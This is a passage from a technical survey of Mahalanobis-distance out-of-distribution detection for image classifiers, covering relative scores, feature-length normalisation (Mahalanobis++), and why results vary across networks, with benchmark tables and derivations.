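Kamoi and Kobayashi studied a ResNet with 512-dimensional embeddings, trained on CIFAR-10, and used SVHN's house numbers as the OOD data. They split the Mahalanobis sum into two partial scores, one using the nine directions with the largest variance, which account for about 70% of the total variance, and the other using the remaining 503.

They also introduced the marginal Mahalanobis score, which does not use class labels. It fits a single Gaussian to all training embeddings, with overall mean $\mu_0$ and overall covariance $\Sigma_0$, and measures

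$$s_0(x)=(\phi(x)-\mu_0)^T\Sigma_0^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_0)$$

All of the scores below use the last embedding only, without changing the input image:

| Score | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all 512 directions | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis, directions 1–9 | 88.09% |
| Mahalanobis, directions 10–512 | 94.05% |
| Marginal Mahalanobis, all directions | 93.92% |
| Marginal Mahalanobis, directions 10–512 | 93.94% |
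| Euclidean distance from the mean | 89.33% |

Dropping the nine directions with the most variance cost nothing, and neither did dropping the class labels.

Kamoi and Kobayashi then tested whether the small-variance directions help with classification by training logistic regression classifiers on different subsets of the directions. The first nine directions gave an accuracy of 94.1%, the same as all 512. Directions 10–512 gave only 20.5%, where guessing would give 10%. It makes sense that nine directions are enough, because ten class means always lie in a nine-dimensional subspace, although they describe their choice of nine as arbitrary.

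The accuracy test used the same directions as the marginal score, computed without subtracting the class means, so it should be compared with the fifth row of the table. Directions that are nearly useless for choosing a class worked as well as the full embedding for detecting house numbers. The directions in the third row are somewhat different because they come from the within-class covariance, so the accuracy test does not directly show that they are useless for classification.

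This result undermines the original justification for the score. Lee and colleagues derived the score from the same Gaussian model that produces a softmax classifier, which suggests that it measures something like the classifier's confidence. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that most of its success comes from information the classifier hardly uses. When they added back the 2018 detector's input change and its use of several layers, the marginal score stayed within one percentage point of the class-based score on all 18 combinations of network and datasets they tried.

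If the marginal score and ODIN, which is based on the softmax, use different information, combining them should improve detection. It usually did, but not always. In one test, the networks were trained on CIFAR-100, and the detector was fitted on SVHN and tested on scene photographs. Adding ODIN raised the AUROC from 71.6% to 84.5% for a DenseNet but lowered it from 76.7% to 56.4% for a ResNet.

Two other papers also suggest that the low-variance directions carry the signal. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) fitted a Gaussian to embeddings of normal images from ImageNet-trained networks, and found that the low-variance directions were the crucial ones for recognising anomalies. A Gaussian fitted to only the most relevant of these directions performed about as well as the full one. *MaRS* (2026), which scores residual vectors from medical images,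 measured the ratio of OOD deviation to ID variance in each direction. On average, this ratio was 1.64 times larger in the low-variance directions than in the directions that hold the first 90% of the variance.

Kamoi and Kobayashi also found an exception when they tested networks trained by metric learning, which learn to place examples of the same class close together, on two datasets of handwritten characters. For one such network, the marginal Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 57.5%, while the Euclidean distance, which depends little on small-variance directions, reached 72.4%. For an ordinary classifier with the same architecture, the Mahalanobis score reached 80.7% and the Euclidean distance 47.5%. How useful the small-variance directions are therefore depends partly on how the network was trained. Janiak and colleagues likewise found that the number and position of the useful directions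 vary among newer networks.

### CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) studied a harder problem, with CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as a near-OOD test set. They used a Wide ResNet, which is a ResNet with more feature maps per layer.

This time the signal was in the large-variance directions. OOD images had clearly larger average terms than ID images in the top 120 directions, but about the same averages in the rest. The remaining directions still made up a large part of the total, and the AUROC of the full score was only about 75%, as expected from dilution.

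Ren and colleagues repeated Kamoi and Kobayashi's partial-sum test on these data. As they added directions from the top, the AUROC peaked at 79.7% with 76 directions. Removing the top directions from the full set lowered it. The marginal score, which had done very well on house numbers, reached 52.9%, hardly better than guessing.

One solution would be to keep only the top directions, but the developer would have to choose how many. Ren and colleagues found the best number, 76, by trying every possible value on the test data, which a developer without OOD examples could not do.

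### The relative score as a likelihood ratio

Instead of choosing directions, Ren and colleagues subtracted the marginal score:

$$s_{\text{rel}}(x)=\min_c\,(\phi-\mu_c)^T\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu_c)\;-\;(\phi-\mu_0)^T\Sigma_0^{-1}(\phi-\mu_0)$$

The second term is the same for every class, so subtracting it does not change which class is nearest. The relative score is negative whenever an embedding is closer, in Mahalanobis distance, to some class than to the overall Gaussian.

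The idea comes from comparing two probability models. Let $p_c$ be the density of the Gaussian for class $c$, and $p_0$ the density of the overall Gaussian, which serves as a model of the background. Write $D_c$ and $D_0$ for the two squared distances. The log densities are

$$\log p_c(\phi)=-\tfrac12D_c-\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma-\tfrac d2\log2\pi$$

$$\log p_0(\phi)=-\tfrac12D_0-\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma_0-\tfrac d2\log2\pi$$

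Subtracting the second from the first gives the log of the likelihood ratio:

$$\log\frac{p_c(\phi)}{p_0(\phi)}=-\tfrac12(D_c-D_0)+\tfrac12\log\frac{\det\Sigma_0}{\det\Sigma}$$

The terms with $2\pi$ cancel. The determinant term remains, but it is the same for every class and every image, so leaving it out does not affect the ranking. This depends on the shared covariance. If each class had its own covariance matrix, the determinant would vary between classes and could change which class gives the highest ratio. The factor $-\tfrac12$ reverses the order, so a high relative score means that no class fits the embedding much better than the background does.

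An earlier paper by Ren and other co-authors used the same kind of ratio for generative models, which assign a probability to the input itself. The method does not require Gaussians. With a more flexible learned density model fitted to the CIFAR-100 embeddings, the class densities alone gave an AUROC of 76.1%, and dividing by a background density raised it to 78.3%. The Gaussian version did better, at 81.0%.

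### A simulation with one useful direction

To show why the subtraction helps, Ren and colleagues simulated two classes in 1,024 dimensions. The classes have means of $-1$ and $+1$ in the first coordinate and zero in the others, and every coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.25 around the class mean. The OOD points come from two groups with means of $-3$ and $+3$ in the first coordinate. The other 1,023 coordinates have the same distribution for in-distribution and OOD points.

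Each OOD group is two units, or eight standard deviations, from the nearest class, which adds 64 to the squared distance. The first coordinate alone separates ID from OOD completely, but the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 83.13%, consistent with the figure of about 83% from the dilution calculation above. The relative score reached 100% because the class Gaussians and the overall Gaussian are nearly identical in the 1,023 shared coordinates, so the noise from those coordinates cancels.

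The simulation puts all the OOD deviation in the coordinate that separates the two classes. If the OOD inputs deviated by the same eight standard deviations in the second coordinate instead, the Mahalanobis score would do about as well as before. The relative score's AUROC would drop to about 50%, because the subtraction would cancel the deviation along with the noise.

### Gains that shrink after fine-tuning

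For networks trained from scratch, the relative score improved on the Mahalanobis score in all three of the tests that Ren and colleagues ran:

| ID data against OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative | Softmax baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 89.71% | 89.27% |
| DNA from known against unknown bacteria | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |

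On the two image tests, the relative score beats the softmax baseline by less than a point, although the baseline needs no covariance matrix. Most of the relative score's gain over the plain Mahalanobis score only closes the plain score's gap to that baseline.

Ren and colleagues also tested large pretrained networks, including the ResNet BiT, before and after fine-tuning them on the ID classes. In the chatbot test, a language model is used to recognise requests that the system does not handle.

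| Network and test | Mahalanobis, pretrained | Relative, pretrained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Relative, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 67.19% | 79.91% | 94.42% | 93.09% |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 84.88% | 89.73% | 99.87% | 98.82% |
| BiT, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 86.70% | 89.87% | 94.57% | 94.94% |
| Language model, chatbot requests | 75.48% | 91.98% | 97.92% | 97.62% |
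| DNA model, bacteria | 48.46% | 60.36% | 55.87% | 72.04% |

Without fine-tuning, the relative score is better in every row, and by 16.5 points for the chatbot requests. After fine-tuning, it keeps its advantage only in the bacteria test, and the plain Mahalanobis score is slightly ahead in three of the five rows. In the first row, fine-tuning raised the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis score by 27 points, a far bigger difference than the choice of score made.

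Ren and colleagues conjecture that pretrained embeddings contain many features unrelated to the ID classes, and that fine-tuning removes most of them, leaving little noise to subtract. This fits the table, but they did not measure how many of these features remained in each network.

Later tests on ImageNet partly support this. Janiak and colleagues found that the relative score lowered the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets from 53.2% to 39.8% for a Vision Transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and not fine-tuned on the thousand standard classes. For twelve networks fine-tuned on those classes, the average was 37.2% with either score. But for DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, the relative score raised the average from 33.8% to 41.4%. So the relative score does not always help networks that have not been fine-tuned.

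### A detector that got worse as the classifier improved

The bacteria test shows another weakness of the plain score. The network reads a DNA sequence of 250 letters and assigns it to one of ten known classes of bacteria, while the OOD sequences come from 60 other classes. Ren and colleagues tracked both accuracy and AUROC while a convolutional network trained:

| Training steps | Test accuracy | AUROC of the Mahalanobis score |
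|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 82.20% | 66.19% |
| 500,000 | 85.71% | 53.10% |

The classifier improved, while the detector became almost useless. The relative score rose along with accuracy and then levelled off.

Fine-tuning the pretrained DNA model had the same effect. The plain score's AUROC peaked at 77.49% early on and ended at 55.87%. The peak is higher than the relative score's final 72.04%, so the plain score can be better if training stops at the right moment. But finding that moment would require OOD examples. Developers usually decide when to stop by checking accuracy on held-out ID data, which here would lead them past the peak. The relative score's advantage in this test is mainly that developers can train the classifier as usual without ruining the detector.

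### What the subtraction removes

The relative score depends only on directions in which the class means differ, because the overall covariance is $\Sigma_0=\Sigma+\Sigma_b$, where $\Sigma_b$ is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, weighted by class size. With $C$ classes, the class means differ in at most $C-1$ directions.

Instead of the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, choose coordinates $t_1,\dots,t_d$ in which $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and $\Sigma_b$ is diagonal, with entries $b_1,\dots,b_d$. Such coordinates always exist when $\Sigma$ has an inverse. At most $C-1$ of the $b_j$ are above zero. If $m_{cj}$ and $m_{0j}$ are the coordinates of the class mean and the overall mean, then

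$$D_c-D_0=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left[(t_j-m_{cj})^2-\frac{(t_j-m_{0j})^2}{1+b_j}\right]$$

Where $b_j=0$, every class mean has the same coordinate as the overall mean, so the two terms cancel. The relative score therefore depends on at most nine coordinates for a CIFAR-10 network and at most 99 for a CIFAR-100 network, however long the embedding is. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so with embeddings of length 1,024 nearly every coordinate can contribute, and the subtraction mostly weakens the ones in which the classes differ little.

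Under the Gaussian model, the softmax probabilities depend on the same $C-1$ coordinates. This may partly explain why the relative score and the softmax baseline did about equally well on CIFAR.

In the two-class example, the overall mean is $(3,0)$ and the overall covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(13,0.25)$. The classes differ only in the first coordinate, so the relative score depends only on that coordinate and can't detect an input that is unusual only in the second.

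| Point | Mahalanobis | Marginal | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class mean $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| $A=(3,0)$, halfway between the classes | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| $B=(0,1.5)$, off to the side of one class | 9 | 9.69 | −0.69 |

Point $B$ is three standard deviations from the centre of a class but gets the same relative score as that centre, and moving it out to $(0,150)$ would not change its score. The marginal score fails in the opposite way, because $A$ gets the most ordinary score of any point although it belongs to neither class. The relative score ranks $A$ above $B$, as the softmax baseline did.

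The lowest relative score, −1, occurs at $(-1.33,0)$ and $(7.33,0)$ rather than at the class means. Each of these points lies slightly beyond its class mean, on the side away from the other class. Moving from the mean in that direction therefore makes a point look more typical of its class at first.

### Why the two papers disagree

House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in style as well as content, so they can be unusual in many directions that don't help distinguish cats from trucks. Like $B$, they are easy to detect without class labels. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share a style, so an unfamiliar class is more likely to resemble $A$, with an unusual mixture of the features that separate the known classes. For such a class, the shared directions mostly add noise.

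The two papers used different networks and, in their main tests, different training data, so other explanations are possible. One of Ren and colleagues' results is easier to compare with Kamoi and Kobayashi's because both used CIFAR-10 as the training data. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the marginal score reached 83.8% and the class-based score 88.5%. Ignoring the class labels therefore lowered performance by almost five points in this test, but did not lower it on house numbers.

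Whether a dataset is near- or far-OOD does not fully predict whether the relative score helps. Averaged over the twelve fine-tuned ImageNet networks of Janiak and colleagues, the relative score lowered the FPR95 from 42.9% to 40.8% on NINCO but raised it from 74.9% to 76.9% on SSB-Hard, although both are near-OOD datasets.

In *WDiscOOD*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of direction. They divided ImageNet embeddings into a part that separates the classes and a residual part that the classes share. They measured the distance to the nearest class mean in the first part and the distance to the overall mean in the second. The class-separating part did better on three of six OOD datasets (two of scenes and one of nature photographs), and the residual part did better on the other three, which included textures.

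A weighted sum of the two distances did slightly better than the Mahalanobis score on average. With a ResNet-50, the AUROC rose from 86.6% to 87.2% and the FPR95 fell from 53.2% to 49.9%. With a Vision Transformer, the AUROC rose only from 94.3% to 94.4%. Chen and colleagues weighted the residual part by 5 for the ResNet-50 and by 1 for the Vision Transformer, so the method has a weight to set, which the plain and relative scores do not.

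*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) focuses on near-OOD inputs. It measures a Mahalanobis distance only within the directions where the predicted class's activations are concentrated. This distance misses a deviation like $B$'s if that deviation lies outside those directions, which is a good reason to use the distance alongside another detector, as the title recommends.

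## Feature length and why normalising it helps

The plain Mahalanobis score works well on some networks and badly on others that classify just as accurately. Müller and Hein start from two such networks trained for ImageNet. SwinV2-B classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly. ViT-augreg, a Vision Transformer trained with augmentation (altered copies of the images) and regularisation (measures against overfitting), classifies 84.5% correctly. At the usual threshold, the Mahalanobis score accepts 58.2% of NINCO's images with SwinV2-B but only 31.3% with ViT-augreg.

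Müller and Hein attribute the difference to the length, or norm, of the embeddings. An embedding's length is its distance from the origin, $\lVert\phi\rVert=\sqrt{\phi_1^2+\dots+\phi_d^2}$, not its number of dimensions.

### How long a Gaussian embedding should be

If the embeddings of class $c$ follow a Gaussian, each one is the class mean plus a random deviation, $\phi=\mu_c+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. Its squared length is

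$$\lVert\phi\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2+2\mu_c^T\varepsilon+\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2$$

The middle term averages zero. The last term is the sum of the squared deviations in all coordinates, so it averages the sum of the variances, which is the trace of $\Sigma$. The expected squared length is therefore

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)+\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$$

Müller and Hein also derive the variance of the squared length. With $\lambda_j$ for the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ and $m_j$ for the coordinate of the class mean along the $j$th eigenvector, their formula simplifies to

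$$\mathrm{Var}\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2=2\sum_j\lambda_j^2+4\sum_j\lambda_jm_j^2$$

Suppose an embedding has 1,024 coordinates, each with variance 1, and the class mean has a length of 32. The expected squared length is then $1{,}024+1{,}024=2{,}048$, with a standard deviation of about 78. The typical length is therefore 45.3, with a standard deviation of 0.9, or about 2%, so nearly all images of the class would have embeddings of almost the same length.

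The formula does not guarantee similar lengths for every covariance matrix. If one direction held most of the variance, the lengths of Gaussian embeddings could vary a lot. Müller and Hein therefore sampled embeddings from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B, and the lengths varied little within each class.

### Testing the two assumptions

The average length of SwinV2-B's real embeddings varied much more from class to class than that of samples from the Gaussian model. Within each class, the lengths also had heavy tails, with extreme values far more common than the Gaussian model predicts. ViT-augreg's lengths were close to the Gaussian model's predictions.

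Müller and Hein then used quantile plots to check whether the embeddings were normally distributed. They subtracted the class mean from each training embedding, picked a direction, and sorted the values along it. A quantile plot shows each sorted value against the value a normal distribution would have at that rank, so normal data form a straight line. The plots for SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another transformer, bent away from the line at the ends, again because of heavy tails, while the plot for ViT-augreg stayed close to it.

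These plots pool all thousand classes. If every class were Gaussian but some were more spread out than others, the pooled values would have heavy tails. The heavy tails in the plots could therefore mean that the classes aren't Gaussian or that they don't share a covariance. The heavy-tailed lengths within single classes are better evidence against the Gaussian assumption.

For the shared covariance they used a more direct measure. Let $\Sigma_c$ be the covariance matrix of class $c$, and let

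$$A_c=\Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c-\Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

For a direction $u$ of length one, $u^TA_cu$ is the relative difference between the class's variance and the shared variance, after whitening. A value of 0.5 means that the class has 50% more variance in that direction. The average of its square over all directions has a closed form:

$$\mathbb E_u\big[(u^TA_cu)^2\big]=\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A_c^2)+\mathrm{tr}(A_c)^2}{d(d+2)}$$

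Averaging this over the classes gives the variance-deviation score, which is zero if all classes share one covariance matrix. It was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3-B and 0.05 for ViT-augreg. The square roots of these scores show that a class's variance typically differs from the shared one by about 51%, 49% and 22%, respectively. Sampling error is too small to explain this, since Gaussian classes with a common covariance and ImageNet's roughly 1,280 images each would score only about 0.002.

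### Why short embeddings pass as familiar

Two equally common classes might have embeddings with the same spread in angle but different lengths, around 10 in the first class and 30 in the second. If deviations grow in proportion to length, the standard deviation in each direction might be 1 in the first class and 3 in the second. The variances are then 1 and 9, which average to a shared variance of 5.

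With 1,024 directions, ordinary images of the short class have an average Mahalanobis score of $1{,}024\times\tfrac15\approx205$, and those of the long class average $1{,}024\times\tfrac95\approx1{,}843$. The threshold has to be high enough to accept most of the long class. To score as high as an average long-class image, an unfamiliar image near the short class would have to lie three times as far from the short class's mean as that class's own images do.

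SwinV2-B shows this pattern on real images. Müller and Hein plotted embedding length against the Mahalanobis score and found that longer embeddings got higher scores, whether the image came from ImageNet or NINCO.

An experiment confirmed the effect of length by multiplying every NINCO embedding by a constant $\alpha$ while leaving the ImageNet embeddings unchanged. This changes lengths but not directions. At $\alpha=2$ the detector flagged every NINCO image as out-of-distribution, and at about $\alpha=0.5$ it accepted all of them. It still accepted all of them at $\alpha=0$, where every embedding is the zero vector whatever the image. The score at the origin is the smallest value of $\mu_c^T\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ over the classes, and for this network that value is below the threshold.

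That explains a weakness Bitterwolf and colleagues had reported. Their tests include 17 kinds of synthetic image, some plain black or a single colour, which should be easy to reject. Images with so little variation often produce weak activations throughout the network and therefore short embeddings. Müller and Hein count a test as failed if the detector accepts at least 10% of its images. The plain Mahalanobis score failed 5 of the 17 tests with ConvNeXtV2-B (a modern convolutional network), 10 with SwinV2-B and 14 with a transformer first trained with CLIP, a method that matches images with their captions.

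### The Mahalanobis++ procedure

Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every embedding by its length:

$$\hat\phi(x)=\frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}$$

The developer normalises all training embeddings in this way, computes the class means and shared covariance from the normalised embeddings, and normalises each new embedding before scoring it. The rest of the method is unchanged, and there is no setting to tune.

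Only differences in length matter. Multiplying every embedding by the same number would have no effect, because the covariance matrix would change to match. In the two-class example, normalising gives both classes a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, so the shared covariance fits both, and the variance-deviation score falls from 0.64 to zero.

Normalising improves results less consistently on real embeddings. The table gives Müller and Hein's results for six networks, all pretrained on datasets larger than the standard ImageNet. Each FPR95 is an average over five OOD datasets, including NINCO. ViT-augreg and ViT-augreg2 are different fine-tunings of the same pretrained network.

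| Network | Variance deviation | FPR95 | Failed noise tests (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 → 0.12 | 41.6% → 26.7% | 10 → 0 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 → 0.15 | 39.8% → 32.5% | 6 → 3 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 → 0.18 | 25.0% → 21.0% | 5 → 0 |
| CLIP ViT-B | 0.17 → 0.08 | 43.2% → 28.1% | 14 → 0 |
| ViT-B-augreg2 | 0.14 → 0.07 | 54.2% → 38.2% | 16 → 7 |
| ViT-B-augreg | 0.05 → 0.05 | 25.7% → 28.3% | not reported |

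Normalising improved detection in the five networks where it brought the class variances closer together. But the deviation score poorly predicts which network will detect best. ConvNeXtV2-B has the lowest FPR95 before normalising despite having one of the highest deviations, while ViT-B-augreg2 has a fairly low deviation and the highest FPR95.

The two augreg networks are the most informative pair, since they share an architecture and a pretrained starting point. ViT-B-augreg2 classifies slightly better, but its feature lengths vary much more, and the plain score accepts twice as many OOD images as it does with the other network. Normalising closes well over half of that gap but leaves about ten points, so length accounts for a large part of the difference but probably not all of it.

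Müller and Hein also looked at which familiar images the detector wrongly rejects. With SwinV2-B, the 5% of ImageNet test images above the threshold came from 634 classes before normalising and from 728 afterwards. With about 50 test images per class, rejecting 5% at random would draw from a little over 900 classes, so normalising removes only part of the unevenness between classes.

### Results on 44 ImageNet networks

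Averaged over all 44 networks, the results were:

| Score | FPR95, five datasets | FPR95, NINCO | AUROC, five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% | 89.1% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 42.9% | 91.2% |
| Relative | 41.8% | 49.2% | 89.8% |
| Relative, normalised | 38.9% | 43.2% | 90.4% |

Normalising the embeddings improved FPR95 for 41 of the 44 networks with the plain score and for 39 with the relative score. The relative score gains less, probably because a long embedding raises both distances that its formula compares, so part of the effect of length already cancels.

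Normalising improves the plain score by 7.6 points on average, or 6.6 without one network, a ResNet-50 with contrastive training. This training pulls images of the same class together and compares only the directions of their embeddings, so it doesn't constrain their lengths. On this network, the plain score had an FPR95 of 95.5%, about the same as random guessing, and normalising lowered it to 44.5%.

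The three headline networks, which failed no noise tests after normalising, also did better than average. Across the 39 networks for which Müller and Hein report noise results, normalising cut the average number of failed tests from 9.1 to 3.3 out of 17. However, 20 of the 39 still failed at least one test, including 16 of the 18 trained only on the standard ImageNet. One of those 18, a ConvNeXt-B, failed 16 tests before normalising and 15 after, so short embeddings cannot be the only reason noise images pass as in-distribution.

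Normalising also helps on smaller images. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, Müller and Hein tested eight networks against six OOD datasets. Normalising lowered the plain score's average FPR95 from 52.5% to 44.1% and improved every network, by between 2 points for a ResNet-34 and 14 for a small SwinV2. They describe the gains as smaller than on ImageNet, although the average drop of 8.4 points is slightly larger than the ImageNet one. Normalising did not improve the relative score, which stayed at 56.5%.

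### The networks that got worse

Normalising raised the plain score's FPR95 for three ImageNet networks:

| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ViT-B-augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L-augreg | 21.0% | 23.9% |

Müller and Hein argue that normalising did not help the two ViTs because their feature lengths already varied little and did not correlate with the score, and their embeddings were close to Gaussian. This does not explain why normalising caused a loss of almost three points. The loss suggests that the small remaining differences in length helped to identify OOD images in these networks.

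Müller and Hein do not explain the ResNet-50 result, where the effect of normalising depends on the dataset and the measure. FPR95 improved from 75.5% to 65.4% on the near-OOD datasets but worsened from 32.2% to 43.0% on the far-OOD datasets. The average AUROC over all five datasets rose from 86.5% to 87.5%. Normalising more clearly harmed the relative score, raising its FPR95 by 8 to 13 points on the ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152.

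Janiak and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in an independent test. Across their twelve fine-tuned transformers, the plain and relative scores both had an average FPR95 of 37.2%, which normalising lowered to 36.0% and 36.1% respectively. The plain score improved on ten of the twelve, most of all on a CLIP network, where FPR95 fell from 33.5% to 27.8%. On the other two, both ViTs pretrained on the larger ImageNet, FPR95 rose from 35.7% to 38.7% and from 25.3% to 28.2%, about the same loss that Müller and Hein saw with their augreg ViTs.

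The choice of networks probably explains much of the difference in averages. Janiak and colleagues' twelve networks include no SwinV2 or convolutional networks, and many of Müller and Hein's largest gains came from those. Both studies support trying normalisation on a new network, but a developer should not expect a gain of seven or eight points. Janiak and colleagues also argue that dividing by the full length is rarely the best choice, and they divide by an adjustable power of the length instead.

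### Length as a signal in its own right

Normalising discards one number per image, the length of its embedding, so two embeddings that point in the same direction become identical. The classifier uses this length, since a longer embedding in the same direction generally makes the softmax more confident.

Several researchers have therefore proposed length as an OOD score. According to Müller and Hein's summary, Park and colleagues argued in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) that the length of an embedding is equivalent to a confidence score and that OOD images typically have shorter embeddings. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) attributes this to training pushing the network to produce long embeddings for the images it learns from.

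A geometric argument supports the same conclusion. Late in training, the embeddings of each class tend to gather tightly around their mean, while the class means spread out evenly in different directions, a pattern called neural collapse. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) argues that training embeddings must be long enough to fit this arrangement. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with two-dimensional embeddings so they could be plotted, and found that SVHN's images of house numbers clustered near the origin.

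If OOD images do have short embeddings, the plain Mahalanobis score makes them harder to detect, because it gives short embeddings low scores. Normalising the embeddings would remove this problem but would not use their length to help detect OOD images.

Müller and Hein dispute that out-of-distribution inputs generally have shorter embeddings. In the pretrained networks they measured, NINCO's embeddings were often longer than ImageNet's, and mainly the noise images had shorter ones. They point out that Park and colleagues worked mostly with simple networks trained for a very long time. This plausibly explains the difference, because complete neural collapse requires training long after the training error reaches zero, as *MahaVar* notes. A detector that rejects short embeddings could therefore catch a black square and still miss an unfamiliar animal. *Block Selection Method* itself warns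 that unrecognisable images can activate a network strongly.

Feature length is more promising as an OOD score when the developer can shape it during training. According to Müller and Hein, Haas and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train a network on normalised embeddings and then use their length before normalisation as the score. *BootOOD* (2025) trains a separate part of the network to detect OOD images by the length of their embeddings, using artificial OOD embeddings made from in-distribution ones. Someone who has only a trained network can't use either method, which is the case Mahalanobis++ addresses.

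It is less clear why normalising during training helps. Haas and colleagues suggested in 2023 that it brings on neural collapse sooner. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) supports this, since normalising made classes more compact in VGG17, an older convolutional network, and lowered its detection error by 3.83 points. But in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), adding a penalty on distance to the class centre made classes compact and worsened detection. The paper's detector still normalises embeddings before computing the Mahalanobis distance, so the benefit of normalising may not come from compact classes.

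## Why the same score works on one network and fails on another

Müller and Hein ran sixteen detection scores on each of their 44 ImageNet networks. The plain Mahalanobis score had the lowest average FPR95 of the sixteen on ViT-B-augreg and the highest on the ResNet-50 with contrastive training. The table compares it with the softmax baseline and a nearest-neighbour score, which measures the distance to nearby training embeddings.

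| Network | Accuracy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Softmax baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-augreg | 84.5% | 25.7% | 54.3% | 46.5% |
| ViT-L-augreg | 85.8% | 21.0% | 50.6% | 40.2% |
| DeiT3-L, ImageNet only | 85.8% | 45.3% | 54.0% | 60.3% |
| ViT-B-augreg2 | 85.1% | 54.2% | 47.5% | 55.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B | 86.2% | 43.2% | 35.6% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 78.7% | 95.5% | 47.0% | 54.0% |

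The Mahalanobis score is 29 points better than the nearest-neighbour score in the first row and 48 points worse in the last. It is better on 35 of the 44 networks and worse on the other 9. ASH-S, a score that prunes and rescales the network's activations, has by far the worst average FPR95 of the sixteen scores, at 90.7%, but the best FPR95 on the contrastive ResNet-50, at 40.6%.

The feature-length problem also explains the last row, since Mahalanobis++ reaches 44.5% on that network. It cannot explain the first row, where the Mahalanobis score stays far ahead after normalising.

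### Accuracy is a loose guide

More accurate networks tend to be better detectors when their accuracies span a wide range. The accuracies in Müller and Hein's table run from 75.5% to 90.1%, and the correlation between accuracy and the plain score's FPR95 is about −0.64.

But a developer usually chooses among networks of similar accuracy, and accuracy hardly helps predict how well the score will work on each of them. Fifteen of the 44 networks have accuracies between 84% and 86%, and their FPR95 ranges from 21.0% to 54.2%. ViT-L-augreg and DeiT3-L classify equally well, but the Mahalanobis score accepts more than twice as many OOD images on DeiT3-L than on ViT-L-augreg.

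Janiak and colleagues also found that networks with much higher accuracy, often by over ten points, were not reliably better at detection. In their tests, a ViT with 78.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 35.7%, while BEiTv2, another transformer, had 85.5% accuracy and a worse FPR95 of 40.2%.

### The useful directions move

Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the ID embeddings that explain these differences. They took published transformers from several families, including ViT, DeiT3, BEiTv2, EVA-02, CLIP and DINOv2. For each model, they fitted the class means and shared covariance to the ImageNet training images, then measured FPR95 on the same five OOD datasets that Müller and Hein used.

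They began with the eigenvector terms of the Mahalanobis sum. For direction $j$, they defined the separation as the average term for OOD images minus the average term for ID images:

$$S_j=\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{OOD}}[a_j^2]-\mathbb E_{\text{ID}}[a_j^2]}{\lambda_j}$$

They also recomputed the whole score from only the first $K$ directions, and again from only the last $K$.

Large separations did not guarantee a low FPR95. A BEiTv2 fine-tuned on the thousand ImageNet classes had larger separations in many directions than one fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes, but it detected OOD inputs no better. This can happen because $S_j$ compares averages, while FPR95 also depends on how much the ID scores vary around their average.

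Some networks reached almost their best FPR95 with few directions, and others needed most of them. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K and not fine-tuned did best using mainly the small-variance directions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found the opposite in VGG-13, an older convolutional network, where projecting the embeddings onto the large-variance directions improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons. Dropping the small-variance directions can therefore improve the score on one network and worsen it on another.

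### Two numbers from the ID embeddings

Janiak and colleagues then compared detection results with many measures of the embeddings' geometry, and settled on two.

Local intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the embeddings use within a small neighbourhood. Doubling the search radius around a point takes in about twice as many neighbours if the points lie along a line, four times as many on a flat sheet, and $2^m$ times as many in $m$ dimensions. Suppose the $k$ nearest neighbours fill an $m$-dimensional ball evenly, and $r_k$ is the distance to the farthest of them. The chance that a neighbour lies within distance $r$ is then $(r/r_k)^m$. It follows that $-\log(r/r_k)$ averages $1/m$, so inverting the average over the neighbours recovers the dimension:

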